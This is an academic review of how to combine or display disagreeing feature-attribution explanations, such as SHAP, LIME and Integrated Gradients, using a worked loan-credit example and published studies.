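Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, argued by analogy with prediction, where an average of several models often beats a single one. They scaled each method's results to add up to 1 and averaged them. Their proof supposes that a true attribution t exists. If the methods give e₁ to e_J and their average is ē, then

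mean of ‖eⱼ − t‖² = ‖ē − t‖² + mean of ‖eⱼ − ē‖²

The typical squared error of a method equals the squared error of the average plus the spread between methods. Since the spread can't be negative, the average never has a larger error than the typical method, and it improves on that method most when the methods disagree most. It can still do worse than the best method. These errors are also measured against a single true attribution, and it is far from obvious that one exists when two exact methods give +0.5 and −0.5 for the same feature.

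Rieger and Hansen tested averaging on five image classifiers. They covered the parts of a photograph in order of relevance and measured how quickly the classifier's output fell. On one classifier, the average scored 81.1 and the best of six single methods scored 77.8. On another, the two tied at 80.9, and on the other three the average scored higher by smaller margins. The best single method varied by classifier, so any one method chosen in advance would have scored below the best on at least one of them. On small images of handwritten digits and clothes, the average was only about as good as the best methods. Rieger and Hansen suggest that simple tasks leave less uncertainty to average out. If so, averaging may also help less with credit files, which have far fewer features than even a small image.

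Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, treated the mean as one of a family of aggregates that minimize total distance from the methods' results. The mean minimizes squared distance, and the median minimizes absolute distance. They also found that averaging two very simple explanations can produce the most complex one possible. If one method gives two features the scores (−1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), each explanation has only one nonzero score, but the average, (−0.5, 0.5), has two of equal size. To avoid this, they moved from the single explanations towards the mean only as long as the result got simpler.

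### Resistance to manipulation

Someone who wants to hide what a model relies on can try to change the explanation without changing the decision. Sarpong and Commey summarise attacks in which a barely visible change to an image hardly affects the model's output but greatly changes the gradient-based attributions.

Rieger and Hansen tested whether an average of several methods' explanations is harder to manipulate than a single method's. Their attacker knew the network and the methods, could alter only the image, and tried to make the explanation resemble that of a different image. Across a hundred images, the attack raised the correlation with the target explanation by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods, but by only 0.54 for an average of three. An alteration that changes one method's explanation as intended often has little effect on another's, so the attacker has to find one that works on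 all of them. Measured by squared error, however, the average did hardly better than the best single method.

The protection also depends on who the attacker is, because a lender controls the model while an applicant can alter only the application. Rieger and Hansen note that earlier attacks on a network's weights carried over to all the explanation methods tested. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues showing that a model can discriminate on real data and still look harmless under LIME or KernelSHAP. If a lender's model produces misleading results under every method in the ensemble, their average will be misleading too. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) states that aggregated explanations have resisted attacks better in numerous contexts, but it leaves testing its own ensemble to future work.

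### Combining results on different scales

For the loan applicant's missed payments, gradient times input gave 6 and Integrated Gradients gave 2. Averaging the raw numbers would let the method with the largest numbers dominate. The usual solution is to divide each method's results by the sum of their absolute values, which keeps the signs and makes the sizes comparable. *MESD* (2026), which proposes a measure of whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people, scales SHAP and LIME results this way before taking a weighted average.

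| Method | Open accounts (a) | Missed payments (m) | Repayment history (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | +0.28 | +0.33 | −0.39 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.08 | +0.33 | −0.58 |
| Shapley values | −0.07 | +0.43 | −0.50 |
| Removing one feature | −0.07 | +0.43 | −0.50 |
| Average | +0.05 | +0.38 | −0.49 |
| Range | −0.07 to +0.28 | +0.33 to +0.43 | −0.58 to −0.39 |

Gradient times input assigns more than a quarter of its total attribution to open accounts, and two of the methods give accounts the opposite sign. An officer who saw only the averages would miss this disagreement and conclude that missed payments raised the risk, repayment history lowered it, and open accounts hardly mattered.

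A spread bar fixes this by adding a line from −0.07 to +0.28 through the point at +0.05 for accounts. Because the line crosses zero, the officer can see that the methods disagree on the direction. The lines for the other two features each stay on one side of zero, which means all four methods agree on those directions and the officer can state both.

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, drew a chart of this kind for a person in a census dataset. Each feature had a vertical line for the range, coloured dots for the separate results and a red star for the average. But the dots came from three models, each with its own attribution method, so the range reflected disagreement between models as well as between methods.

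The range suits the bar better than the standard deviation when there are only a few methods, some of them closely related. Removal and Shapley values become identical after scaling, because every removal figure for this applicant is twice the Shapley value. If the lender treated them as one method, the average for accounts would rise from +0.05 to +0.10, but the range would stay the same.

Rieger and Hansen also proposed building the spread into the average, by dividing each feature's average by its standard deviation plus a small constant. This pushes features the methods disagree on towards zero. The separate bar is more informative, because a reader of the combined number can't tell these features from ones that every method scores as unimportant.

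After scaling, the numbers no longer add up to the change in the risk score. Methods that satisfy completeness don't need scaling. The unscaled average of Integrated Gradients and Shapley values is (0, 2.5, −3.5), which still adds up to −1. But accounts get exactly zero in this average, although neither method gives zero. Vascotto and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with three results of v, v and −2v, which average to zero, and suggest that something more complex than the mean could deal with it.

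Some systems use min–max scaling instead, which replaces each value c with (c − min)/(max − min). If the scaling uses the sizes of the attributions, the smallest one becomes 0. Open accounts come last under all four methods, so they always get 0 and their spread bar has no length, which hides any disagreement about the size of their effect. If the scaling uses the signed values, repayment history becomes 0 because its values, −7 and −3.5, are the lowest, even though it has the largest effect.

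Rank voting avoids scales. In a Borda count with n features, each method gives n − 1 points to its top feature, n − 2 to the next, and so on down to 0 for the last. For the loan applicant, repayment history gets 8 points, missed payments 4 and accounts 0. The Kemeny–Young rule, one of the options Bhatt and colleagues include, chooses the order that reverses the fewest pairs of features across all the methods' lists. Both rules report a unanimous order here because they ignore the attributions' signs.

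### Weights based on tests

An unweighted average gives a poor method as much influence as a good one, so several groups have tried to weight the results by some measure of quality.

*WISCA* (Banegas-Luna, Pérez-Sánchez and Martínez-Cortés, 2025) weights explanations by how certain the model is. If the model gives a class the probability p, the explanation gets the weight 1 − 4p(1 − p), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 0 or 1. For numerical predictions, the weight shrinks as the prediction error grows. The method min–max scales the attributions and averages them over all cases to rank the features for the model as a whole.

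WISCA was tested with six types of model on six artificial datasets. Each dataset had 10 to 75 features, of which only three or four determined the outcome. Rankings scored higher when they put those features first. WISCA found all the determining features in four datasets and had the best score in a fifth. Simple voting was perfect on some datasets but fell behind where one of the models had trained poorly. The ordinary mean did well, but the geometric and harmonic means failed because they can't handle zeros and negative numbers.

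These results provide little evidence about a single loan decision. WISCA's weight depends on the prediction, not the attribution method, so LIME and SHAP get the same weight for the same applicant, and their disagreement remains. The score also doesn't reflect whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, do weight the methods themselves. They combine LIME, SHAP and Anchor, which looks for a rule that is enough to fix the prediction. For each case, they score the three explanations on simplicity, stability and faithfulness. One of their weighting schemes, TOPSIS, gives each method the weight

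w = d₋ / (d₊ + d₋)

where d₊ is its distance from the best scores and d₋ its distance from the worst. Each feature then receives points according to its rank in each list, multiplied by the list's weight.

The combined explanation was meant only to avoid coming last on any of the three tests. It mostly succeeded across five datasets, three of them about credit. But on one credit dataset, it had the worst average rank for faithfulness under one weighting scheme and tied for worst under the other. SHAP was more stable than the combination on all five datasets. The tests used only five or ten cases per dataset, and few of the differences in faithfulness were statistically significant. The simplicity score is also weak evidence because it depends only on ranks and gives every ranking without ties the same value.

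The most developed version comes from Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*. They calculate new weights for every prediction, choosing the non-negative weights with a sum of 1 that give the combined explanation the best score on a chosen test. One test is sensitivity, or how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Another is infidelity:

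mean of [ Σ cᵢIᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

Here I is a random change to the input. The sum is the change in output that the attributions predict, and the rest is the actual change. Infidelity is a faithfulness test, which checks an attribution against what the model does when its inputs or parts change. Because both tests use squared distances, finding the weights is a standard optimisation problem with a reliable solution.

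On 500 photographs, the optimised weights gave lower infidelity than any individual method or the plain average for all five classifiers tested. Infidelity was measured on test changes that had not been used to set the weights. For the image classifier DeiT, it was 0.335 with optimised weights, 0.385 for the best individual method and 0.449 for the plain average. The plain average did worse than the best individual method on all five classifiers, which weakens the case for equal weights that Rieger and Hansen's results had supported.

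For many methods, the weights ranged from almost 0 to almost 1 depending on the photograph, and weights that suited one classifier did not suit another. Weights chosen for one test could also do worse than the plain average on another. On the classifier VGG16, minimising infidelity gave explanations with a sensitivity of 0.644, compared with 0.596 for the plain average. Decker and colleagues also warn that a weakness shared by all the methods can carry over into the combination.

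### The objection from a credit-risk study

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a display of averaged attributions for credit decisions and then checked whether the average was meaningful. They trained a combination of five models on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. They ran SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50, applied min–max scaling and averaged the two methods' results.

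SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. Kendall's rank correlation for those eight was only 0.43, meaning the methods agreed on the order of 20 of the 28 pairs of features and reversed the other eight pairs. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, ranked only eleventh for SHAP. Pratama and Tseng conclude that an average of such rankings is "an artefact of the normalisation" rather than a consensus.

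The evidence is limited to one dataset and two methods. With eight features, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with anything from no relation to a fairly strong one (p = 0.18). Some of the difference may come from LIME's random sampling and the different numbers of applicants. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact correlation. Whenever two methods rank the features differently, the scaling helps determine which feature comes first in the average, though nobody chose it for that purpose.

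An averaged result can also be misreported when a language model puts it into words. Pratama and Tseng passed the four leading features to Phi-2, a small language model from 2023, which wrote an explanation for the loan officer. In the one case they audited, the explanation listed the applicant's age, income and loan purpose as raising the risk, although all three had lowered it according to the attributions. It also left out the loan amount, which was by far the largest factor. The prompt had included the signs but not how reliable they were. Across applicants, the more common sign for income appeared in only 53% of cases.

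### How far weights and spread answer the objection

A spread bar solves part of this problem. If the display showed that home ownership ranked anywhere from first to eleventh, the officer would not mistake its place in the average for a finding. But if the system passes on only four features, the scaling used in the average can still determine which four.

Weighting each method by how well it predicts the model's behavior in a test can replace that accident with a reason, but someone must still choose the test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines infidelity and two other established tests. One keeps only the features that an explanation names and checks whether the output is preserved, and the other deletes those features and checks whether the output changes sharply. Any two of the three tests can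 rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that choosing a test is not a neutral matter of measurement, and that the setting can justify some of the choices involved but may leave others open.

The loan applicant example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose the lender uses the unscaled attributions and sets the weights to minimise infidelity, as Decker and colleagues do, but has three ways of changing the input.

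| How the test changes the input | Resulting weights | Open accounts (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Removes one feature at a time | Removal 100% | −1 |
| Removes every possible set of features, equally often | Shapley values 92%, Integrated Gradients 5%, removal 3% | −0.46 |
| Changes the features very slightly | Gradient times input, practically 100% | +5 |

Each version is a reasonable faithfulness test, and each gives nearly all the weight to the method most similar to it. The optimised average is therefore close to the result of a single method, and the lender's choice of test determines the sign of open accounts. A lender that uses weights should keep the spread bar over the four original methods, because it would still show the disagreement.

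Pratama and Tseng prefer combining sets of features to combining scores. They recommend that when two methods agree on which features matter but rank them differently, the display should show the features that appear on both lists, or on either, and treat them all as equal.

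## The case for showing only what the methods agree on

Treating the shared features as equal avoids reporting an order that only the scaling produced. A consensus display extends this restraint to every claim by stating what most or all methods agree on and marking or hiding the rest. A claim that holds under every reasonable method doesn't depend on which software the lender bought, and an applicant can't overturn it by running another of those methods. The lender also has less room to pick the method that gives the most convenient reason. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) describes this risk for cases where the two sides' interests conflict.

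Supporters of consensus displays also prefer to leave out a feature when the methods disagree about it. If two sound methods give a feature opposite signs, showing only one of them is arbitrary, and an applicant may close an account because of it.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a full ranking sometimes cannot do better than a coin toss. They consider models trained several times on data with correlated features, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. They ask for a ranking that is faithful, meaning it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do; stable, meaning it is the same for every retrained model; and complete, meaning it ranks every pair of features. If one training run gives income the larger attribution and the next gives it to the debt-to-income ratio, a stable and complete ranking must still put the same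 feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

When two features are interchangeable in the data, each ranks above the other half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Reporting a tie removes the contradiction but leaves the ranking incomplete. The theorem doesn't apply to a lender whose training procedure always produces the same model, but the argument also applies to attribution methods. If two methods order a pair of features differently, any full ranking contradicts one of them.

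### Statements that hold for every good model

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, worked out what remains when a display drops every contested statement. They start from the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given type whose error on the data is at most a tolerance ε. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Check that all models in the set agree on whether the prediction is above or below the reference prediction.
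2. Keep only the features whose attribution has the same sign in every model.
3. Among those, state that A matters more than B only if A's attribution is larger in size in every model.

Keeping only the rankings that the methods agree on gives a partial order, which ranks some pairs of features and leaves others unranked. A diagram shows this order with arrows between the ranked pairs.

A small demonstration used five neural networks trained on artificial data with four features, the first two of which played identical roles. Four networks ranked the second feature above the first, and one reversed them. Averaging put the second feature on top, and a standard measure of agreement between the rankings gave 0.87 out of 1. But the network that reversed the two features had the second-lowest error of the five. The partial order correctly leaves those two features unranked relative to each other,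 since their roles were identical, and still ranks both above the third. It drops the fourth, which had no effect on the outcome, because the networks disagreed on its sign.

Laberge and colleagues also proved that every ranking in their partial order holds in any average of the attributions, or the ranks, of models from the set. The consensus display therefore never contradicts these averages and only leaves out some of their rankings.

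In one of their real cases, the cheapest house in a set of sale prices, the missing garage lowered the best-fitting model's predicted price. Other models with at most slightly higher error disagreed on whether it lowered or raised the price, so the explanation left the garage out. For one of the most expensive houses, garage size stayed in the explanation.

Another case compared two defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. A 22-year-old Black man with no prior convictions had a higher risk score than a 54-year-old white man with three. Among models built to imitate COMPAS, the best-fitting one attributed part of the gap to race, but some with a loss at most 2% higher gave race the opposite sign. Age raised the score and ranked first in all of these models. The imitations used seven features, while COMPAS uses 137, so the result shows that the gap can be explained without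 race but doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race.

For each case, a single model with d features gives d signs and d(d − 1)/2 comparisons of size. Laberge and colleagues measure how useful their display is by the share of these statements that it keeps. This share was 54% for random forests that predicted income, with the tolerance set about three percentage points above the best error rate.

### From models to methods

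We can apply the same rule to attribution methods by keeping the model fixed and comparing methods instead of models. For the loan applicant, each method gives six statements, three about whether a feature raised or lowered the score and three about which of two features had the larger effect. All four methods agree that missed payments raised the score, that repayment history lowered it, and that repayment history had the larger effect. They disagree about whether open accounts raised or lowered the score, so the rule drops that statement and the two comparisons involving open accounts, leaving three of the six.

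The rule also omits two comparisons on which all four methods agree. Each method gives accounts a smaller effect than either of the other features, but the rule compares only features that passed the sign test. A tool for methods could reasonably keep those comparisons.

Deciding which methods belong in the set is harder. Models can be chosen by how well they predict, but attribution methods have no equivalent error rate, since faithfulness tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Sarpong and Commey instead propose that disagreement is informative only when the methods share a baseline, a path from baseline to input, a way of changing the input, and a definition of the model's output when some features are missing. This condition would rule out many familiar comparisons. For example, it would exclude comparing Integrated Gradients with Shapley values, because Integrated Gradients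 moves all features together, while Shapley values switch them on one at a time.

The choice of methods can reverse the consensus. If a lender ran only gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, both would indicate that open accounts raised this applicant's risk, but if it ran only Shapley values and removal, both would indicate that the accounts lowered it. Agreement is reassuring only if the methods differ enough that they could have disagreed.

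### Shared top features

A simpler rule takes the top k features from each method and keeps only the features on every list. With k = 2, the loan applicant's display contains repayment history and missed payments. With k = 3, it contains all three features, because the rule ignores signs. On Pratama and Tseng's loan data, the intersection of the two top-ten lists would drop home ownership, LIME's top feature, while the union would keep it.

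*XMENTOR* (Roy, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that applies a combined rule inside a code editor, where a model predicts which files contain bugs. The tool runs LIME, SHAP and BreakDown. BreakDown adds features one at a time and credits each with the change it makes to the prediction. The tool first looks for features that the methods rank similarly, then keeps those whose sign all three agree on. In the worked example, only three of seven features pass, but the tool is set to show five, so it relaxes the rule to a majority vote. In the final list, the methods disagree on the sign of three of the five features, and one feature they all agreed on has dropped out.

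Users can hover over a feature to see how consistent it is, and can switch to the separate results. Even so, a minimum list length defeats the purpose of a consensus display, because the tool has to fill the list with disputed claims whenever the methods agree on little. Of the 37 practitioners who tried the plugin, 86% wanted the combined view as their default and 30% valued a side-by-side view. The study recorded these preferences but did not measure whether anyone found more bugs.

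Thackshanaramana B applies thresholds to the whole explanation. The reliability score is the average rank correlation over all pairs of models that make the same prediction. The lender reports the explanation if the score is above 0.7, adds a warning if it is between 0.5 and 0.7, and treats no single explanation as definitive if it is below 0.5. When the score came from four models, a fifth model agreed with them in 89.2% of high-scoring cases and 34.1% of low-scoring ones. The paper calls the score a heuristic without formal guarantees. If the score compared methods instead of models, the loan applicant's explanation would get a perfect 1 despite the split over accounts, because the methods order the features identically.

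### An 80% rule for signs

A sign rule detects that split. For example, the lender could use the 80% threshold from the IPCC's maps and state a direction only if at least 80% of the methods agree on it.

| Feature | Raised the score | Lowered the score | Agreement | If the display hides disputes | If the display marks disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments (m) | 4 methods | 0 methods | 100% | Raised the risk | Raised the risk |
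| Repayment history (h) | 0 methods | 4 methods | 100% | Lowered the risk | Lowered the risk |
| Open accounts (a) | 2 methods | 2 methods | 50% | Nothing | Disputed, two methods each way |

An officer who needs one defensible reason for a decision can take it from either version. The version that hides the accounts feature is shorter and leaves no contradiction to explain. But it gives the impression that the model used only two features, and any numbers shown beside them no longer add up. Under Shapley values, missed payments and repayment history contribute 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, while the score differs from the baseline by −1, because the hidden feature contributes the other −0.5.

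If the display leaves out accounts, a reader may also conclude that they had no effect. Marking accounts as disputed prevents this misreading, provided that readers notice the mark. The display then needs separate labels for features with little effect and features with large but disputed effects, as the IPCC's advanced rule has for rainfall.

Such labels need a second threshold. Suppose a feature counts as important under a method if it receives more than 5% of that method's total attribution, and the display compares signs only for features that are important under at least two thirds of the methods. Accounts receive 28%, 8%, 7% and 7%, so they pass and the display marks them as disputed. Neither 5% nor 10% is obviously the wrong cut-off, but at 10% the label changes to "no clear effect", because accounts are important only under gradient times input.

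The 80% threshold has a similar weakness. With four methods, all of them must agree, because three out of four is only 75%, but with five methods, one can differ. If the lender added six more gradient-based methods that all gave accounts a positive sign, eight out of ten would agree and the display would no longer show the disagreement.

### Why not accept a large majority?

Requiring unanimity avoids that problem, since an extra method can remove a statement but never add one. It can look absurdly strict, though. Laberge and colleagues consider a case where 999 models support a statement and one contradicts it, and their rule still excludes the statement.

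They give two reasons. First, a majority rule can produce inconsistent orders. For example, eight of ten methods might rank three features A, B, C, while one ranks them B, C, A and another C, A, B. Nine methods then put A above B and nine put B above C, but only eight put A above C. A 90% rule would draw arrows from A to B and from B to C, and readers would conclude that A ranks above C, which the rule doesn't support. Second, the dissenting model is good enough to meet the tolerance. If it were worse than the others, a slightly lower tolerance would exclude it.

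The second reason is much weaker for attribution methods. Nobody can exclude a poor method by lowering an error tolerance, so a single bad one can keep a feature off the display. Even with good methods, the display can state less as more are added. If each method independently had a 95% chance of giving a feature its usual sign, four methods would all do so about 81% of the time, ten about 60% and twenty about 36%. Real methods are not independent, so the fall would usually be slower. A lender could also keep a feature off the display by adding a method that contradicts the rest. The sensible protection is to choose the methods before seeing any results and to publish the list.

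### When the applicant can change the disputed feature

The loan applicant can't undo missed payments or rewrite a repayment history, but can close an account. Closing some accounts would help: with the other two features unchanged, halving the accounts feature, a, from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk score from −1 to −2. Closing all of them would hurt, because reducing a to 0 raises the score to 0. A display that hides accounts leaves out the only feature the applicant can act on soon. Laberge and colleagues did not address features that people can change, leaving them to future work.

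Marking the direction as disputed is safer here than telling the applicant either that accounts raise the risk or that they lower it. An applicant who learned that accounts raised the risk might close all of them, whereas the mark gives the applicant a reason to ask the lender to rerun the model with fewer accounts. Defenders of hiding disputed features can argue that showing a single direction would have been dangerous, but that danger is a reason to mark the features rather than hide them.

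Attributions often differ on important features, at least when they come from different models. Thackshanaramana B found that 76.8% of pairs of models with the same prediction differed on at least one of their top three features. A swap between third and fourth place is enough to count as a difference, and only 8.0% of pairs had no top-three feature in common. Still, a display that shows only what the methods agree on may leave out important features.

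### Narrower questions

A designer can look for questions on which the methods agree, instead of leaving out what they disagree on. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2024) divides the data into regions where interactions between features, a common cause of disagreement, are weaker, and explains the model separately in each. *GRANITE* extends this to disagreements caused by correlated features. *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* works with groups of features, such as patches of an image, which allows coarser claims.

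Both routes lose information in the credit example. In a region where every applicant has exactly one open account, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and removal agree, as they do with a one-account baseline, but the explanation leaves out the effect of accounts. With grouping, the only group that doesn't interact with features outside it is the whole file, because accounts interact with both other features. The methods could then agree only that the file as a whole lowered the score by 1.

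### Training the model so that explainers agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. They train a neural network to predict well and, at the same time, to make two attribution methods give similar results. Training minimises a loss of the form

L = (1 − λ) · ℓ_task − λ · [ μ · s + (1 − μ) · p ]

Here ℓ_task measures prediction errors, s is the correlation between the two methods' rankings, and p is the correlation between their raw scores. The setting λ determines how much agreement counts against accuracy, and μ divides the weight between the two correlations. (The paper prints a plus sign before the second term, but minimising that version would reward disagreement.)

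The training used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, partly because it requires methods with usable derivatives. On housing data that the network had not seen, the two methods put 96% of feature pairs in the same order, up from 87%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME.

The cost in accuracy depended on the dataset. These figures are for λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.75:

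| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California Housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

The 1.7-point drop in accuracy on the housing data is half of the network's advantage over a linear model, and attribution methods disagree little about linear models. When the training loss rewarded only the correlation of raw scores (μ = 0), accuracy on that data fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

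Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the methods were now agreeing on uninformative explanations. They added random features with no predictive value and counted how often at least one ranked among the top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1%. For SHAP on the housing data, it rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. These rates are far below the 98.5% expected by chance, so the explanations still carried information, but more agreement did not always mean fewer errors of this kind. The trained networks also behaved more like linear models, but this doesn't fully explain the increased agreement, because another technique that made networks more linear hardly improved it.

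Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that agreement alone doesn't make a model more interpretable, and they did not test whether it helps people make better judgements. Bove and colleagues find the approach surprising because people normally use explainers to learn about a model, but this approach changes the model to suit the explainers.

All four methods agree on the simpler credit model g = m − 2h. It gives the loan applicant the same score as the original model, but an applicant with a = 2 and the same m and h gets 10 from the original model and −1 from g. The methods agree because g ignores accounts, so their agreement doesn't show what accounts did in the original model. A lender that has not yet chosen a model may reasonably prefer one like g if it predicts about as well. But if the original model has already refused someone, explaining g doesn't explain that refusal.

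## The case for showing each method separately

Someone who has to explain that refusal can leave the model as it is and show the results of all four methods side by side. Supporters of this approach regard the disagreement as a finding because it carries information about the model and about the limits of any single explanation. An average or a consensus list hides that information from the applicant, who bears the consequences.

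### What the gaps reveal about the model

*GRANITE* includes a proof that supports this view. If two methods fill in absent features in the same way, their attributions for a feature differ only by a weighted sum of the joint effects that involve that feature.

The credit example shows how much a reader could learn from this. Removal gives a feature its own effect plus all of its joint effects, while a Shapley value gives it its own effect plus half of each joint effect between two features. If no more than two features interact at a time, then

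own effect = 2 × Shapley value − removal

sum of joint effects = 2 × (removal − Shapley value)

For missed payments, the own effect is 2 × 3 − 6 = 0 and the joint effects add up to 2 × (6 − 3) = 6. The own effects of accounts and repayment history are also 0. An engineer who had never seen the model's formula could therefore work out from the two lists, but not from their average, that no feature had any effect by itself.

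Showing each method's result separately also lets readers see how far an explanation depends on the choice of method, which they can't learn from a single number. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) traces the disagreement mainly to how the methods measure effects, and much less to differences in their quality. Sarpong and Commey go further and call the question of which explanation is correct "usually ill-posed", because the answer depends on which mathematical properties someone wants an attribution to have. They cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy even a small set of reasonable requirements.

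### Keith's argument against combining experts

In *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (*Climatic Change*, 1996), David Keith considered what analysts should do when climate experts disagree. He thought that analysts who had difficulty merging the experts' opinions should take it as a warning to try a different kind of analysis, rather than look for a better merging formula. In his view, too much climate policy analysis was written as if for a benevolent world dictator who would weigh all the costs and benefits at once. He thought real audiences were usually better served by less ambitious analyses, which also depend less on a combined opinion.

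The practical rule appears in a 2009 report that Keith co-wrote for the US Climate Change Science Program (CCSP) and that cites the 1996 article. When experts disagree, analysts should often carry each view through to the decision and see whether the choice changes, because a lone dissenter may be right and all the others wrong. CCSP expects the method of combining the experts' estimates to make little difference if they overlap a lot, but recommends a separate analysis for each school of thought if the schools overlap little. Some deep disagreements turn out to hardly affect the policy conclusions, while others are critical.

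Granger Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, says that a combined judgement may not represent what any expert thinks, and that analysts should never feed one into a non-linear model. Advice to a loan applicant is non-linear because it reverses when an attribution changes sign. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give open accounts attributions of opposite sign, which cancel out when averaged. Advice based on the average would treat open accounts as irrelevant, which neither method supports.

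*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold for River Rehabilitation* reports that river experts differed, sometimes considerably, in how they weighted objectives and in their attitudes to risk. It also suggests analysing such judgements separately to see how each affects the assessment. Planners use climate storylines in a similar way, testing one plan against several possible futures.

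The comparison with experts is imperfect because experts who give different values for the same physical quantity can't all be right, while the four attribution methods each correctly compute a different quantity. The rule still works for attributions because it depends only on what each result would lead someone to do.

### The loan example, decision by decision

Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a risk score above −1.5. The applicant's score is −1, so the lender refuses the loan. The table shows which choices remain under each method if we take a positive number for accounts as advice to close one and a negative number as advice to keep them all.

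| Question | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values | Removing one feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the lender approve the loan? | No | No | No | No |
| What raised the risk most? | Missed payments | Missed payments | Missed payments | Missed payments |
| What else raised the risk? | Open accounts | Open accounts | Nothing | Nothing |
| Should the applicant close an account? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

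The disagreement matters most for an applicant deciding what to do next. It also matters for a letter that lists every factor that raised the risk, but not for an officer who has to apply the cut-off and give one main reason.

The separate results also help settle that step. The applicant's accounts feature is 1, so the +5 from gradient times input is the slope of the score at the applicant's current position, and the score starts to fall as the applicant closes accounts. The −1 from removal means the score would be one point higher with no accounts. Since the score falls at first but ends higher than it began, it must reach a low point in between. The applicant should therefore close some accounts and keep others.

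This matches what the model does when the accounts feature is halved or reduced to 0. With the other two features unchanged, the lender would approve any accounts value between about 0.29 and 0.88. An average of +0.05 suggests that accounts hardly matter, and a "disputed" label doesn't show where to look.

### Evidence for and against a decision

Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes a related design based on research into how people decide. Miller describes two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it. Most explanation tools resemble Bluster, since they recommend an answer and justify it. Miller's alternative, "evaluative AI", doesn't necessarily recommend anything and provides evidence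 for and against whichever options the person wants to consider.

In an example about skin lesions, the tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. For basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, the evidence in favour includes the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding. The evidence against includes its asymmetric shape and itchiness.

Miller's proposal concerns evidence about options and doesn't require several attribution methods, but it suggests how to present them. The −1 from removal is evidence against an applicant's plan to close all the accounts, and the +5 is evidence for a plan to close only one.

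Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists that complicates the case for showing everything at once. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who did best quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it. A tool may therefore work better if it starts with the reader's own proposal than if it opens with four columns of numbers.

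*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether house prices were low, medium or high. The model was wrong on half of the 12 houses. On those houses, people who saw its recommendation and the evidence for it gave the same wrong answer 74% of the time. The figure was 53% for people who saw the evidence on all three price levels but no recommendation, and 54% for people who saw only the evidence behind the hidden recommendation, so most of the improvement seems to come from withholding the recommendation. The fuller evidence helped when the model was right. People who saw it went against the model's correct predictions 24% of the time, compared with 41% for those who saw only the evidence behind the hidden recommendation and 18% for those who saw the recommendation itself. The fuller evidence did not protect people from being misled,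 though. For one house, it favoured the wrong price and everyone chose it.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) found less benefit. They gave 290 people word puzzles and simulated help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who explored evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate overall than those who got only a recommendation, and they took longer (48.5 seconds versus 28.9). The recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people needed before answering yes, even when they could also explore other interpretations. A loan tool that displays "refuse" above four columns of attributions similarly combines a recommendation with other information to explore, so the columns may do little to offset the recommendation.

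### XALIGN, a side-by-side tool

*XALIGN* describes a working tool that shows TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side. The model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Each method has its own panel, with features listed down the side and ranges of their values along the bottom. A red cell means that values in that range push the prediction towards the class the user has selected, and a blue cell means they push it away. A larger square on a cell means that more of the forest's if–then rules involve that range. When the panels have the same colour in the same place and the square is large, the user can have more confidence in the pattern. The tool does not calculate an agreement score, so users must judge agreement by eye.

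The methods stay separate, but each cell shows an average over all the test cases in its range, so an applicant can't see the attributions for their own application. Positive and negative effects on different applicants can also cancel within a cell. Visagreement, an earlier tool that *XALIGN* mentions, compares methods on individual predictions.

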